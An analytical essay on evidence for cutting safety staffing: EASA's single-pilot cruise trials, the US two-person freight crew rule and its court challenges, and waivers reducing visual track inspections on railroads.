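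This is only mildly encouraging for the manufacturers. The airport closure had woken the first officers about four minutes before the fire. Fischer and colleagues have sleep recordings for only two of the three, and both woke from the lightest stage of sleep. A pilot woken from deep sleep by the fire itself might do much worse.

The captains' reports were more worrying. Four of the five rated their fatigue as high while they were alone. On the two undisturbed flights, sleepiness averaged 8 or more on a nine-point scale for much of the shift, and Zon and Roelen add that several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The early start and the ban on coffee surely explain part of this, and no crew flew the same hours with both pilots awake for comparison. But Bainbridge's account of monitoring would predict this result. The whole proposal also depends on captains waking a sleeping colleague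 when necessary, and they were reluctant to do so, although they quickly recognised that the airport closure required it.

### Choosing an airport alone

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, studied workload and decisions in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Nine crews flew two scenarios in September 2024. The resting pilots waited in a briefing room or at the coffee bar instead of sleeping. To simulate recovery from sleep, they had to sit for 15 minutes after returning without touching anything or joining in a decision.

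Nine pilots, each alone at the controls, faced a scenario in which a passenger fell ill on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The passenger lost consciousness, seemed to recover and then became critical, while weather closed Lisbon, the obvious place to land. The pilots mostly coped, and their median rating for mental demand was 3 out of 10. Six called their colleague back only once a diversion had become necessary. Those who called earlier, when a diversion only seemed possible, had less work to do.

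Five of the nine returning pilots broke the 15-minute recovery rule by entering data or joining in the decision, and two of them took up their duties within about 90 seconds of sitting down. Two crews skipped the handover briefing and a third did not finish it. The wait may have seemed pointless because nobody had slept, but several pilots said that a fixed recovery time would not work on a real flight either, particularly if the captain had to wait.

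One pilot, alone in the cockpit, chose to divert to Lisbon because he had missed the notice that it was closed. Zon and Roelen cite this as evidence of how vulnerable a single decision-maker is, since the error was discovered only after the captain returned and the two discussed the options. In another crew, however, the returning captain was the first to propose Lisbon. The organisers had given the closure notice to his colleague while the captain was out of the cockpit. Separating the pilots can therefore do harm both because nobody checks the one who stays and because the one who returns has missed information. No crew flew the scenario with both pilots present throughout, so the trial cannot show how often an ordinary crew would have overlooked the notice.

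In the other scenario, a flight from Munich to San Francisco, a hydraulic system overheated. The lone pilot called for help, and a second hydraulic system began to fail just as help arrived. Workload varied widely and became high for some. The participants considered a working autopilot essential for one person to complete all the recovery steps.

### One pilot for the whole flight

The case for a single pilot from gate to gate was much weaker. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck reviewed the arrangements engineers have proposed. Flying today's airliners with one pilot, as small aircraft are flown, is ruled out because regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft than for airliners. A trained member of the cabin crew could act as a reserve pilot, but would need regular practice. On a cargo flight, the reserve pilot would be an extra person on board, which would cancel much of the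 saving.

A pilot on the ground could help instead. If each flight had its own ground pilot throughout, the airline would still employ two pilots per flight, who would find it harder to talk to each other. To save money, one ground operator would have to watch several flights and step in when something went wrong. That operator would face long quiet periods and sudden demands, much like the pilot in the air, and would depend on a radio link that an attacker might jam or falsify.

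The remaining option is automation. Near the ground, it would have to detect an incapacitated pilot almost instantly, then abandon or complete the take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land. Some small aircraft can already land themselves in an emergency. But an airliner that could do all of this would almost be able to fly itself, leaving the pilot to monitor it and occasionally make an unforeseen decision at short notice.

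### Why equivalence could not be shown

EASA's negative finding was based on the current cockpit design and held only "within the limits of the research".

The manufacturers proposed single-pilot cruise only for cockpits that differed from today's. In a December 2022 presentation, Airbus listed aims for such an aircraft, including managing drowsiness, cutting workload, reducing the risk of error and allowing a safe toilet break. Zon and Roelen also assumed that the aircraft would automatically avoid other traffic and begin an emergency descent if it lost pressure. But the trials used simulators of existing Airbus types. The manufacturers had given no details of how their planned systems would work, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would replace a second pilot. The study is fairly good evidence that one pilot in an existing cockpit is not an equal substitute for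 two, but it provides hardly any evidence about the planned cockpits, which nobody outside the manufacturers could examine.

The trials were also too small to prove equivalence. Buch told a stakeholder workshop in February 2024, according to minutes published by EASA, that about ten crews per task could not give statistically relevant results. Even if all nine A350 crews had performed perfectly, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 28%, by the formula used earlier for driverless cars. Niedermeier and Buch intended the trial to reveal hazards, and it did. The American task force of 1981 could draw on the record of 19 million departures by two-person jets, but no airline had a record of long cruises with one pilot awake.

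EASA might have approved single-pilot cruise on the same evidence if the burden of proof had been different. Lone pilots were hardly slower at the urgent firefighting steps, most kept their workload within limits, and nobody measured an increase in accidents. But EASA required a demonstration of safety, and the evidence did not provide one for incapacitation, cross-checking or sleep inertia.

### Did the unions block it?

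The consortium consulted the interested parties throughout. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the manufacturers, the trade association IATA for the airlines, and two pilots' federations, the European Cockpit Association and the international federation IFALPA. The FAA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation, also took part. Ferraiuolo records who attended but not what each side argued. Zon and Roelen report that the manufacturers considered cockpits already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, given suitable new systems and training. By their cost estimates, airlines had little reason to press for the change unless regulators also relaxed the duty limits.

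The pilots' unions campaigned against both proposals. ALPA published a white paper on the dangers of single-pilot operations in 2019 and followed it in 2025 with its medical argument about the second pilot. When EASA announced its conclusion in June 2025, IFALPA called it a "clear validation" of pilots' safety concerns, in a statement that Aviationline reprinted as *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. That somewhat overstates the finding, since the researchers had not shown that single-pilot cruise was dangerous. IFALPA did add that the conclusion was not final.

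The limits on the project's publicity could be cited as evidence that unions obstructed it. Ferraiuolo writes that the subject proved "very sensitive" and drew growing attention, especially from professional associations and unions. In September 2023 EASA asked the consortium to stop updating its website. The researchers opened no LinkedIn account, and EASA kept the project out of public events. The closing event was planned as a public one for at least 50 outsiders but became a restricted online meeting of 28 people. Zon and Roelen also ruled out monitors that record heart or brain activity, because they thought pilots would find them too intrusive to accept.

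None of this explains the result. Heart monitors would not have checked a lone pilot's choice of airport or shortened anyone's sleep inertia. Unions forwarded the invitation to the A320 trial to their members, and their federations attended all three workshops. The most damaging gap in the evidence was the lack of detail about the new cockpit systems, which only the manufacturers could have supplied. They may have withheld it for commercial reasons, or the designs may not have been ready.

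### The smart cockpit

Vasile reports that EASA had signalled the outcome in January 2025, when it made new cockpit technology a precondition for smaller crews in its safety plan for the year. The final risk assessment followed in June, about four years after the work began. The decision, which trade papers called a pause, left the two-pilot rule in place, and EASA turned its rulemaking towards better equipment for two-pilot crews. As of June 2026, EASA's account of the project included no date for resuming work on smaller crews.

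EASA first wants a "smart cockpit" that would take over some of the pilots' workload, monitor their performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and address security threats. Manufacturers would have to prove its benefits with data and experience from normal two-pilot flights before EASA considered anything further. Passengers would face little extra risk in the meantime, and safety might improve even if two pilots always remained in the cockpit.

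Two-pilot flights are well suited to testing an incapacitation alarm, because its alerts can be compared with what the other pilot notices. But incapacitation is rare. Showing with 95% confidence that an alarm misses no more than one incapacitation in 1,000 takes about 3,000 incapacitations without a miss. At one per million pilot-hours, that would require 3 billion pilot-hours. Drowsiness is far easier to study. If pilots do notice some impairment in a colleague twice in 1,000 flight hours, 3,000 cases would take about 1.5 million hours to collect, though an alarm that detects a dozing pilot may still miss a stroke.

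It is harder to learn from such flights how a pilot behaves alone, because conversation keeps people awake and a colleague corrects some errors before anyone records them, as a safety driver does in a test car. At some point EASA would have to let a pilot fly alone on a real flight or rely on much larger simulator trials.

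## Two-person crews on American freight trains, 2013 to 2026

Until June 2024, an American freight railroad could run a train with one person without federal permission, because no federal regulation set a minimum crew. Supporters of two-person crews therefore had to make the case for a new rule, whereas European airlines needed EASA to change its existing rules before they could leave one pilot alone at the controls. Getting the crew rule took almost eleven years, and in September 2026 the railroads were still trying to overturn it.

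The average freight crew shrank from around five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to Judge Rosenbaum in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit decision that upheld the rule. The engineer now does nearly all the driving, while the conductor leads the crew and deals with mechanical trouble. The largest railroads, known as Class I, still run all their main-line trains with at least two people. One-person freight crews work mainly on smaller railroads, either regional railroads (Class II) or short lines (Class III), of which there are about 600.

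### Lac-Mégantic and Casselton

In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had parked it for the night without setting enough hand brakes, and it rolled downhill into the town. The explosions and fires killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to leave the area. A month later the FRA asked its Railroad Safety Advisory Committee to review whether crew size affects safety. The committee's working group had not agreed on any recommendation by its April 2014 deadline.

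During that review, a crude-oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota. One train had a crew of two and the other had three. The FRA credited the crews with "heroic actions" that kept the oil fire from getting out of control.

In March 2016 the FRA cited both accidents when it proposed a minimum crew of two, with exceptions for operations that it thought posed little risk. Neither accident is clear evidence for that minimum. A lone engineer's train destroyed a town at Lac-Mégantic, but the Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the accident. A second person might have set more brakes, or might have made the same mistake. At Casselton larger crews contained a fire, but the extra people helped only after the collision, and their value depends on what a lone engineer could have done with outside help. In 2019 the FRA decided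 that one person with a well-planned emergency procedure could have managed the same response, though that would depend on how soon anybody else could reach the train.

The FRA conceded in 2016 that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It relied on the two accidents and six research reports. The reports described the engineer and conductor as a joint cognitive system, meaning that they share the mental work of running a train, and discussed fatigue, teamwork and the extra attention that new control technology demands. None of the reports compared the accident rates of one-person and two-person crews.

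### The withdrawal of 2019

In May 2019, during Donald Trump's first presidency, the FRA withdrew the proposal. It now called the link between the two accidents and crew size "tangential at best". The agency said the research reports raised issues for railroads to consider but did not show that one-person crews were less safe. It also argued that a crew rule would hold back automation, which it expected to reduce human error.

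The agency also declared that its decision overrode any state law requiring a minimum crew, which would have left railroads free to run one-person trains everywhere.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the withdrawal in 2021. It held that the FRA had in effect adopted a nationwide one-person rule after inviting public comment only on a two-person rule. It also found that the agency had not addressed the safety concerns in those comments and had given no safety or economic reason for overriding the states. The court accepted that the FRA could abandon its own proposal, and it did not say that the evidence favoured two-person crews. The lack of data counted against the agency because it was forbidding the states to require a second person.

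### What the 2024 rule requires

The FRA proposed a new rule in July 2022 and issued it in April 2024. Since 10 June 2024, the rule has required at least two crew members on every train unless an exception applies. The second person must travel with the train but may be outside the locomotive cab if the two can talk to each other directly. The rule therefore does not guarantee that anyone is sitting beside the engineer to notice a missed signal.

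The requirement does not apply to some operations, including trains driven by remote control, certain tourist and passenger trains, and freight trains moving through a mine or plant at 10 mph or less while being loaded. For ordinary freight, how a railroad can qualify to use a one-person crew depends on its size and cargo.

| Freight operation | What the railroad needs for a one-person crew |
|---|---|
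| Class II or III, already running this way for two years before June 2024 | Written notice to the FRA; may keep carrying hazardous cargo |
| Class II or III, new operation without high-risk hazardous cargo | Written notice before starting |
| Class II or III, new operation with high-risk hazardous cargo | Special approval |
| Class I, any cargo | Special approval |

A train counts as carrying high-risk cargo if it has 20 or more loaded tank cars of certain dangerous materials, or even one carload of the materials that security regulators consider most sensitive.

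A railroad that only has to give notice must still have written procedures for a derailment, a chemical leak, a disabled train, an incapacitated engineer and a request from an ambulance crew to clear a crossing. Staff must stay in radio or wireless contact with the engineer and know when to start a search if contact is lost. The locomotive must also have a working alerter, which stops the train if the engineer does not respond. Railroads that already ran one-person trains had until June 2026 to install an alerter.

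These terms were easier on small railroads than the FRA's 2022 proposal. After comments from their trade association and others, the agency dropped a complete ban on one-person crews carrying high-risk cargo and let small railroads start other one-person services just by giving notice. But it also tightened the test for special approval from "consistent with railroad safety" to "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew. The new test requires an equivalent level of safety much more clearly than the FRA's ordinary waivers do.

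### How special approval works

A short-line railroad that has hauled grain with one-person crews for ten years would still have to petition the FRA to haul 20 tank cars of a listed chemical with a one-person crew.

The petition describes the route, gradients, speeds, crossings, working hours and technology, and includes up to five years of accident data. It also contains a risk assessment, which comes close to a safety case. The railroad lists every task in preparing, running and securing the train, and assigns each to the engineer, another employee or a piece of equipment. It then identifies each hazard that is new or greater without a second person, and rates how likely and how severe an accident would be. After setting out its remedies, the railroad rates the hazards again and has to show, with evidence, that the operation would be at least as safe as it would be with a two-person crew.

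Anyone, including the crew's union, may then comment for 60 days after the notice appears in the Federal Register. The FRA can also hold a hearing. It aims to decide within 120 days of receiving the petition. If it misses that date, the petition stays pending, and the short line must use two people on the chemical trains until the FRA decides.

The FRA may attach conditions to an approval. The railroad must report accidents, injuries, rule violations, lost communications, hours worked and miles run each year. The agency can reopen the case if a report gives it reason to think that the operation is no longer as safe as it would be with two people. This resembles a reversion condition, but no fixed accident rate automatically brings back the second person.

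To meet the standard, a railroad may rate its risks qualitatively, using judgement and reasoned argument, which makes approval possible. The railroads called the standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice", and that would be true if the FRA insisted on accident statistics. Allowing qualitative ratings also gives the agency a great deal of discretion, because two competent assessors could disagree about how much safety a remedy restores on the same route.

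### What the accident figures show

By 2024 the FRA still had no figure for how many accidents a second crew member prevents. Its most prominent statistics were about human error in general. The FRA reported that accidents caused by human factors rose from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train-miles between 2013 and 2022, an increase of 41%, and from 38.5% to 45.6% of all train accidents. These figures imply that accidents from other causes rose only about 5% per train-mile, so most of the increase in the overall accident rate came from human factors.

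The agency also counted main-track accidents that involved errors in handling a train or arranging its cars. There were 28 in 2013 and between 36 and 77 a year from 2018 to 2022. The FRA described this as an increase of 28.6% to 75%, but a rise from 28 to 77 is 175%.

The rise in errors is weak evidence about crew size, because most of the trains behind the figures already had two people on board. It may be a reason to be careful about any further change, which is how the FRA used it, but it does not show that one-person trains have more accidents.

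The FRA's accident form already recorded how many crew members were on the train, but calculating accident rates also requires the number of miles run with each size of crew. Even with that number, the comparison would be poor, because small railroads run most of the one-person freight trains, and the FRA considers their operations generally less complex than those of Class I railroads. A low accident rate on a quiet branch line would be weak evidence that one person could safely run a three-mile train on a busy main line.

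The Association of American Railroads published the industry's own study, *Analysis of North American Freight Rail Single-Person Crews* (2015), by the consultancy Oliver Wyman. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, NTUF (2024), cited it in a brief supporting the railroads. The association wanted smaller crews, so its members had a stake in the result. The study could still be right, but any comparison between railroads with different crew sizes has to account for their different traffic. The court later said that the railroads had identified no evidence affirmatively showing that crew size has no effect on safety.

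A small railroad's own record is too short to show whether it operates safely. A short line that runs two trains a day over 50 miles of track covers 73,000 train-miles in two years. At the national rate, human error would cause about 0.1 accidents over that distance. The railroad would have a 91% chance of no such accidents at the national rate, and an 82% chance at twice that rate. The FRA said that two years would provide a safety record of reasonable length. For a line this small, meeting the two-year requirement mainly shows that the service exists, and the exception does more to protect established operators than to identify safe ones.

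The FRA specifically expected the rule to reduce only one kind of accident, in which a lone engineer becomes unresponsive on a moving train that has no alerter. It conceded that such an accident may not have happened yet. The rule prevents this accident by requiring an alerter, so the expected benefit supports requiring the device rather than a second person.

### What automatic braking can replace

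Positive train control automatically brakes a train to prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, entry into a section where people are working on the track, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position. A second person in the cab might catch most of the errors that lead to these accidents by watching signals and reminding the engineer of speed limits. Where the system works, it does much of the conductor's job as a lookout.

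The FRA identified eight safety functions of a conductor that the automatic braking system does not perform. The system brakes moving trains, so it would not have set the additional hand brakes needed at Lac-Mégantic, and it cannot replace a crew member who walks back along a train to find a fault. The FRA also pointed to outages, failures to start up and malfunctions, which leave the engineer without the system's protection. It argued that railroads were still learning to use the technology, because the requirement to install it fully had only recently taken effect.

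An alerter replaces even less, since it can stop a train but cannot give first aid. It also takes time to react. The warning cycle lasts about two minutes on locomotives moving at less than 20 mph, and a train near that speed covers more than half a mile in that time.

A conductor's work on the ground does not necessarily require riding on the train, and Class I railroads proposed ground-based conductors as an alternative. The FRA cited the growing length of trains as a reason for caution, but length does not clearly favour a conductor in the locomotive. On a train nearly three miles long, that conductor might need an hour to walk to a fault near the rear, and a colleague in a road vehicle could sometimes get there sooner. The conductor on board would have the advantage in remote country, or when a blocked crossing cuts off the road. Regulators could compare the two arrangements by measuring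 response times on particular routes, which is more practical than waiting for enough accidents to compare them.

### Two views of the same record

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule in five federal appeals courts. A judicial panel picked the Eleventh Circuit at random to hear all the cases together, and on 11 August 2026 that court upheld the rule by two votes to one. Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote for the majority and Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented. Under American administrative law, the judges had to decide whether the agency had the power to make the rule and had explained it reasonably, not whether two people are safer than one. Courts defer heavily to the agency's expertise in such cases.

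The railroads argued that Congress had authorised safety rules only "as necessary", so the FRA could not act without evidence that the rule was essential. The majority read the phrase as letting the agency decide when to regulate. It found enough support for the rule in research on teamwork, trends in train length and human error, doubts about new technology, and accounts from crew members and other members of the public. A former engineer had described how his conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and warned a child off the track after the horn and bell had failed. Rosenbaum wrote that demanding statistical certainty would mean waiting for enough one-person trains to crash, and she cited an earlier ruling that an agency need not wait for harm to occur before acting to prevent it.

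Such accounts deserve more weight than the railroads gave them in calling them anecdotes, because they describe averted accidents, which accident databases omit. But people have little reason to send in a story about a day when the second person made no difference or distracted the engineer. The accounts therefore show that conductors sometimes save lives, but not how often.

Branch's main objection was that the FRA had rejected much the same evidence in 2019. An agency may change its mind, but it must explain why if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact. The majority answered that the 2019 decision no longer counted as a policy because the Ninth Circuit had struck it down. Even if it did count, the majority added, the FRA had adequately explained the change by citing its second look at the research after that ruling and newer safety trends.

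Branch pointed out that the FRA had acknowledged changing its position, both in the rule and in its brief. She also checked the dates of the supposedly new evidence. The claim about longer trains relied on a study that used data from 2008 to 2017 and dated from May 2019, the month of the withdrawal. The concern about new technology was based on a 2009 report that the FRA had already considered and found insufficient. Human error continued to rise after 2019, but the agency had not linked the increase to crew size.

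Branch has the stronger case on the facts. Little had changed between 2019 and 2024 except the FRA's view of what to do when evidence is missing. The agency came close to admitting this in its 2022 proposal, when it said it had given too much weight in 2019 to the lack of safety data. A regulator can reasonably respond to uncertainty with caution, and the law gives it wide discretion to do so. The FRA's explanation would have been more convincing if it had relied on that judgement and put less weight on trends that were old or unrelated to crew size.

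The judges also disagreed about wages. The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for alerters, paperwork and petitions. It left out the pay of second crew members whom railroads would otherwise have removed, because it said a railroad could avoid this cost by qualifying for an exception or getting special approval. The railroads called these lost savings the largest cost of the rule. They noted that the estimate for the 2016 proposal had been as high as $27.7 million, and attributed most of the decrease to the exclusion of these wages.

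The majority found that this could not explain the difference, because the 2016 estimate had included only about $2 million for second crew members after exceptions, less than a tenth of the gap. It also held that the law did not require the FRA to weigh costs, because Congress had removed the word "appropriate" from the statute. Branch agreed that the FRA did not have to do a cost-benefit analysis, but thought that an agency that chose to do one could not leave out an obvious cost. At the hearing, the FRA had said that it expected two people to remain the general rule. If so, many railroads would keep paying for the second person, and even a successful applicant would pay until its application was approved.

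This is Branch's strongest point, although the railroads never produced a good estimate of their own for the final rule. The rule's costs and benefits depend on how many one-person trains it will prevent. It costs little and protects hardly anyone if railroads would have kept two people anyway, but if they would have cut thousands of posts, it may cost a great deal in wages and prevent serious accidents. The FRA put no dollar figure on the safety benefits and left out the wages, so its analysis does not show whether the second person is worth the money.

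### The campaigns for and against

The unions and their allies were far more successful at mobilising comments. The FRA received about 13,500 comments on the 2022 proposal over 146 days, and more than 98.5% supported it. The comments show how strongly rail workers and their supporters felt, but they do not measure public opinion, and much of the support came from people whose jobs or safety were at stake.

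The railroads put more effort into legal and economic arguments. They warned of surging labour costs and called the rule one of the most consequential in American railroad history (Chiem, 2024, *Railroads Ask 11th Circ. To Void New Train Crew Size Rule*). The US Chamber of Commerce, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the taxpayers' foundation filed briefs on their side. A coalition of states, the engineers' union and an association of rail labour lawyers supported the FRA. SMART-TD, the union that represents conductors and other train crew, joined the case as a party.

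The railroads also suggested that the FRA had made the rule to please a political constituency and had designed special approval so that the agency could always find a reason to refuse. The majority dismissed this as speculation. The unions did want the rule, but wanting to protect jobs does not rule out a genuine concern for safety.

According to Reuters' *Les compagnies ferroviaires américaines de fret voient leur recours rejeté*, the rule followed a union campaign to preserve crew sizes and closer scrutiny of rail safety after a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. The derailment may have helped get the rule finalized, but it cannot have prompted the proposal, which the FRA published in July 2022. The FRA had first taken up crew size because of Lac-Mégantic, and the 2021 court ruling had reopened the issue.

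Congress did not set a minimum crew size by statute. NTU's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, written by opponents of the rule, complains that the FRA acted although Congress had refused to do so. A statute would have been harder for a later administration or a court to undo. With only a regulation, each side could hope the next change of government would reverse the outcome, as had happened in 2019.

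### Why the Trump administration defended the rule

The government began defending the rule in court under President Biden, whose Transportation Department told the Eleventh Circuit that the railroads had exaggerated the costs, according to Law360's *Association of American Railroads v. Federal Railroad Administration, et al*. It kept defending the rule after Trump returned to office in 2025, although his administration favoured deregulation and the FRA had abandoned the same idea in his first term. The conductors' union SMART-TD (2025) described its lawyer arguing alongside one from the Justice Department at the hearing in June 2025. The two sides were still disputing the FRA's change of position in late July 2026, Chiem (2026) reported in *Railroads, Feds Spar Over Train Crew Size Rule In 11th Circ*.

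After the victory, the engineers' union, BLET, thanked the administration for its "commitment to two-person crews". That is the union's account of the government's motives. In court, the government explained why it considered the rule lawful, not why it wanted to keep it.

Political ties with the rail unions are a plausible motive. In July 2026 the administration also proposed stricter English tests for Mexican crews who bring freight trains over the border, and a firm 10-mile limit on how far they may drive into the United States. Two large rail unions praised the plan, and the engineers' union had long objected to the use of these crews, partly to protect jobs. The railroads say that the first Trump administration approved the practice in 2018, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration pushes tougher English rules for Mexican train crews* (2026). The second administration was closer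 to the unions' position than the first on both crew size and border crews.

It did not always side with labour. That same summer, legislators were asking the FRA not to rescind its certification requirements for dispatchers and signal workers, according to the Progressive Railroading headline *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements*. The railroads had also asked the agency for relief from other rules, including a waiver to do fewer visual track inspections.

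The government also had legal reasons to defend the rule, regardless of its view on crew size. A ruling that safety regulations need statistical proof would have made it harder to issue other rules, perhaps including the one on border crews. To repeal the crew rule, the FRA would have had to reverse itself again and explain why, though the evidence had hardly changed. Repeal would also have exposed railroads to different crew laws in different states, because the 2024 rule is meant to override state laws as well as set a federal minimum. These reasons are inferred from the government's position, and no official is on record as giving them.

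Presidents Obama and Biden appointed the two judges who upheld the rule, and Trump appointed Branch, who dissented, so the judges did not follow the administration's politics either. But Branch's dissent fits her approach in another case. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, she wrote the opinion that struck down a 2025 order by Trump's Transportation Department on a joint venture between Delta and Aeromexico, partly because the department had not explained why it used a narrower market analysis than in other cases.

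In September 2026, railroad groups asked the full Eleventh Circuit to rehear the case. *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule* (Curley, 2026) reports their argument that the panel had expanded agencies' power and gone against Supreme Court precedent. The request was apparently still pending in early October. If the court grants it and strikes down the rule, railroads will again need no federal permission for a one-person crew, but they will have to follow any state law that requires two.

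## Fewer visual track inspections on American railroads, 2018 to 2026

The freight railroads had more success with a request for fewer visual track inspections. FRA rules generally require a person to inspect busy main lines twice a week, on foot or from a vehicle moving slowly enough for the inspector to see the track properly. In December 2025 the agency let railroads cut this to once a week on lines that they also measure by machine every month. Nobody could say how many accidents a second crew member prevents, but track defects are common enough to count, and the railroads had counted tens of thousands. Most of those counts measure how well people and machines find the faults that the machines are built to find. They provide much less evidence about what happens to other faults when people inspect the track less often.

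### What a machine measures and what a person sees

Geometry equipment rides on a locomotive, a special car or a boxcar in an ordinary train, and measures the position of the rails under the train's weight. It records the distance between the rails (the gauge), dips and sideways kinks, the difference in height between the two rails, and whether a curve suits the speed limit. Brad Kerchof, a former research director at the railroad Norfolk Southern, says in FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* that an inspector in a vehicle is very unlikely to find a geometry defect where geometry cars run often. The inspectors' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), agrees that the machines find more geometry defects than inspectors do.

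An inspector also looks for faults that do not show up as a change in the rails' position. Twelve senators counted 17 kinds of these, including broken ties, missing spikes and obstructions that a train could hit, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025). The FRA has said that the machines cannot directly detect poor drainage, overgrown vegetation or defective joint bars, which hold rail ends together. Switches are the clearest case because they have moving parts that wear, and the 2025 waiver does not require the machine to measure the diverging route through them.

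According to BMWED, a person is needed to find 74% of track defects, a figure quoted in the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). If that is a share of the kinds of defect in the rulebook, it is a poor measure of how much danger the machines miss. The railroads reply that the machines detect the effects of these defects. Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads argues in The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* that if the ties or the stone under them fail, the rails will move. That is often true, but a good inspector would find the problem earlier, and a fallen tree does not move the rails at all.

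Railroads have never needed permission to run track geometry equipment as often as they like. A waiver only lets them send people to inspect the track less often, and the conductors' union SMART-TD concluded that the aim was to cut labour. Gary Wolf, a derailment investigator who supports the waivers, accepts that cost matters. He compares running both automated and visual inspections in full to a toll road that installs automatic tolling but keeps all its toll collectors.

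### Trials, refusals and two lawsuits

In 2018 the FRA approved a four-phase trial by the railroad BNSF on about 1,350 miles of track in Nebraska and Wyoming. Each phase added machine inspection and reduced visual inspection, and BNSF had to meet a stricter safety benchmark before moving to the next. BMWED sued, arguing that the FRA could suspend a safety rule only if the test required it, and won a partial halt in May 2019. The D.C. Circuit lifted the halt that October in *Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division/IBT v. Department of Transportation* (2019), accepting the FRA's explanation that nobody could test a new mix of inspections while keeping the old schedule in force.

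The other large railroads also ran trials. Starting in January 2020, Norfolk Southern cut visual inspections in steps from twice a week to twice a month on about 1,040 miles of track between Virginia and Ohio, while inspecting the track by machine at least three times a month.

BNSF then asked to extend its programme to its whole network. In January 2021 the FRA granted a waiver for the trial territory and the Chicago to Los Angeles route, 4,635 miles there and back, and set conditions under which BNSF could ask to add more territory. That June BNSF asked to add the Chicago to Seattle route and a line in Wyoming.

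In March 2022, under President Biden, the FRA turned down both BNSF's expansion and a network-wide waiver for Norfolk Southern, and ended the remaining trials. It said that its Railroad Safety Advisory Committee, which includes both railroads and unions, was already studying the subject. It told Norfolk Southern that its trial had succeeded but that there was no "conclusive data" that the railroad could offset the risk of fewer visual inspections. Norfolk Southern pointed out that the agency had earlier refused to extend the same trial because it was unlikely to produce significant new data.

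BMWED had sent the only public comment on Norfolk Southern's request. FreightWaves quoted an unnamed former FRA official who said the agency no longer approved any waiver that labour opposed. It also reported that a political appointee now sat on the board that decides waiver requests. The FRA replied that its board was still independent and that railroads often sent too little data. The pattern of refusals fits the critics' account, but the agency was right that the trials had left a gap in the evidence.

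BNSF challenged the FRA's refusal in court. In *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, the Fifth Circuit set the refusal aside because the FRA had given hardly any reasons, and called BNSF's results so far an apparent "unqualified success" (Smith, 2023). Two months later the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2023) pressed the FRA to approve the wider waiver quickly. The FRA refused again in June 2023, arguing that its advisory committee should finish its work first, that BNSF had not shown that a wider waiver would improve safety, and that BNSF's performance so far did not justify one. The advisory committee's working group met 11 times without agreeing, and the FRA closed the task in March 2024.

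That left the FRA without its main reason, and in June 2024 the same court rejected the other two and ordered the agency to expand the waiver. Smith (2024), in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, held that the FRA had applied the wrong test, because a waiver need only be consistent with railroad safety. BNSF had to prove that its waiver met this standard, but not that it would improve safety.

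The judges criticized the FRA for citing the defects that machines miss without explaining why it had been satisfied on that point in 2021. They did not find that fewer visual inspections were safe. One of the three judges dissented in part (Vantuono, *‘Arbitrary and Capricious’*). The FRA complied in August. Two months later it proposed new waiver definitions, which it then dropped. Under them, a railroad could have shown that a waiver was in the public interest with evidence that it would not eliminate jobs or mandatory visual inspections. That would have been hard to show for a waiver meant to reduce visual inspections.

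### What the railroads' numbers measure

In April 2025, three months after President Trump returned to office, the Association of American Railroads asked for a waiver covering all its members. Its main statistic was that the defect ratio on trial track had fallen by 92%, from 3.08 to 0.24, over the life of the programmes (Stephens, 2025, *AAR seeks FRA permission to scale back visual track inspections*). The ratio may be defects per 100 miles tested, the measure that the FRA uses.

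At about the same time, machines began measuring that track more often, crews repaired the defects the machines found, and inspectors looked at some of the track less often. More frequent testing can lower the ratio by itself. Suppose one new defect appears per 100 miles each month, and the railroad repairs every defect a test finds. A test every three months will find three defects per 100 miles, and a monthly test will find one. With monthly tests, defects form just as fast but are repaired sooner, so the track is in better condition on an average day.

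The improvement was therefore probably real, and machine testing followed by repair is enough to explain it. Nothing in the figures suggests that reducing visual inspections helped. Some of the fall could also have come from speed limits, because the standards allow larger irregularities on slower track.

Since railroads may use the machines anyway, the right comparison is between machine testing with full visual inspection and machine testing with less of it, as the court and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) agreed. But according to the FRA's decision letter (2025), several railroads never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum during their trials. Those trials can therefore show what a machine adds to the old schedule, but not what is lost by relaxing it.

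Trials such as BNSF's added machines and cut visual inspections in the same phase, so any harm from fewer visual checks could be hidden by a larger gain from the machines. A better trial would run the machines equally often on two similar sets of lines, send inspectors twice a week to one and once a week to the other, and then have independent inspectors examine the ties and switches on both.

BNSF's best-known comparison is that machines found 4.54 defects per 100 miles and people found 0.01. Here a high number is good, because it measures detection, whereas in the association's figures a low number is good, because it measures the state of the track. BNSF gave the FRA similar figures as raw counts. Its inspectors found 4,796 geometry defects in 39.2 million miles, and its geometry cars found 64,657 in 97% fewer miles:

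4,796 / 39,200,000 × 100 ≈ 0.012 per 100 miles

64,657 / (0.03 × 39,200,000) × 100 ≈ 5.5 per 100 miles

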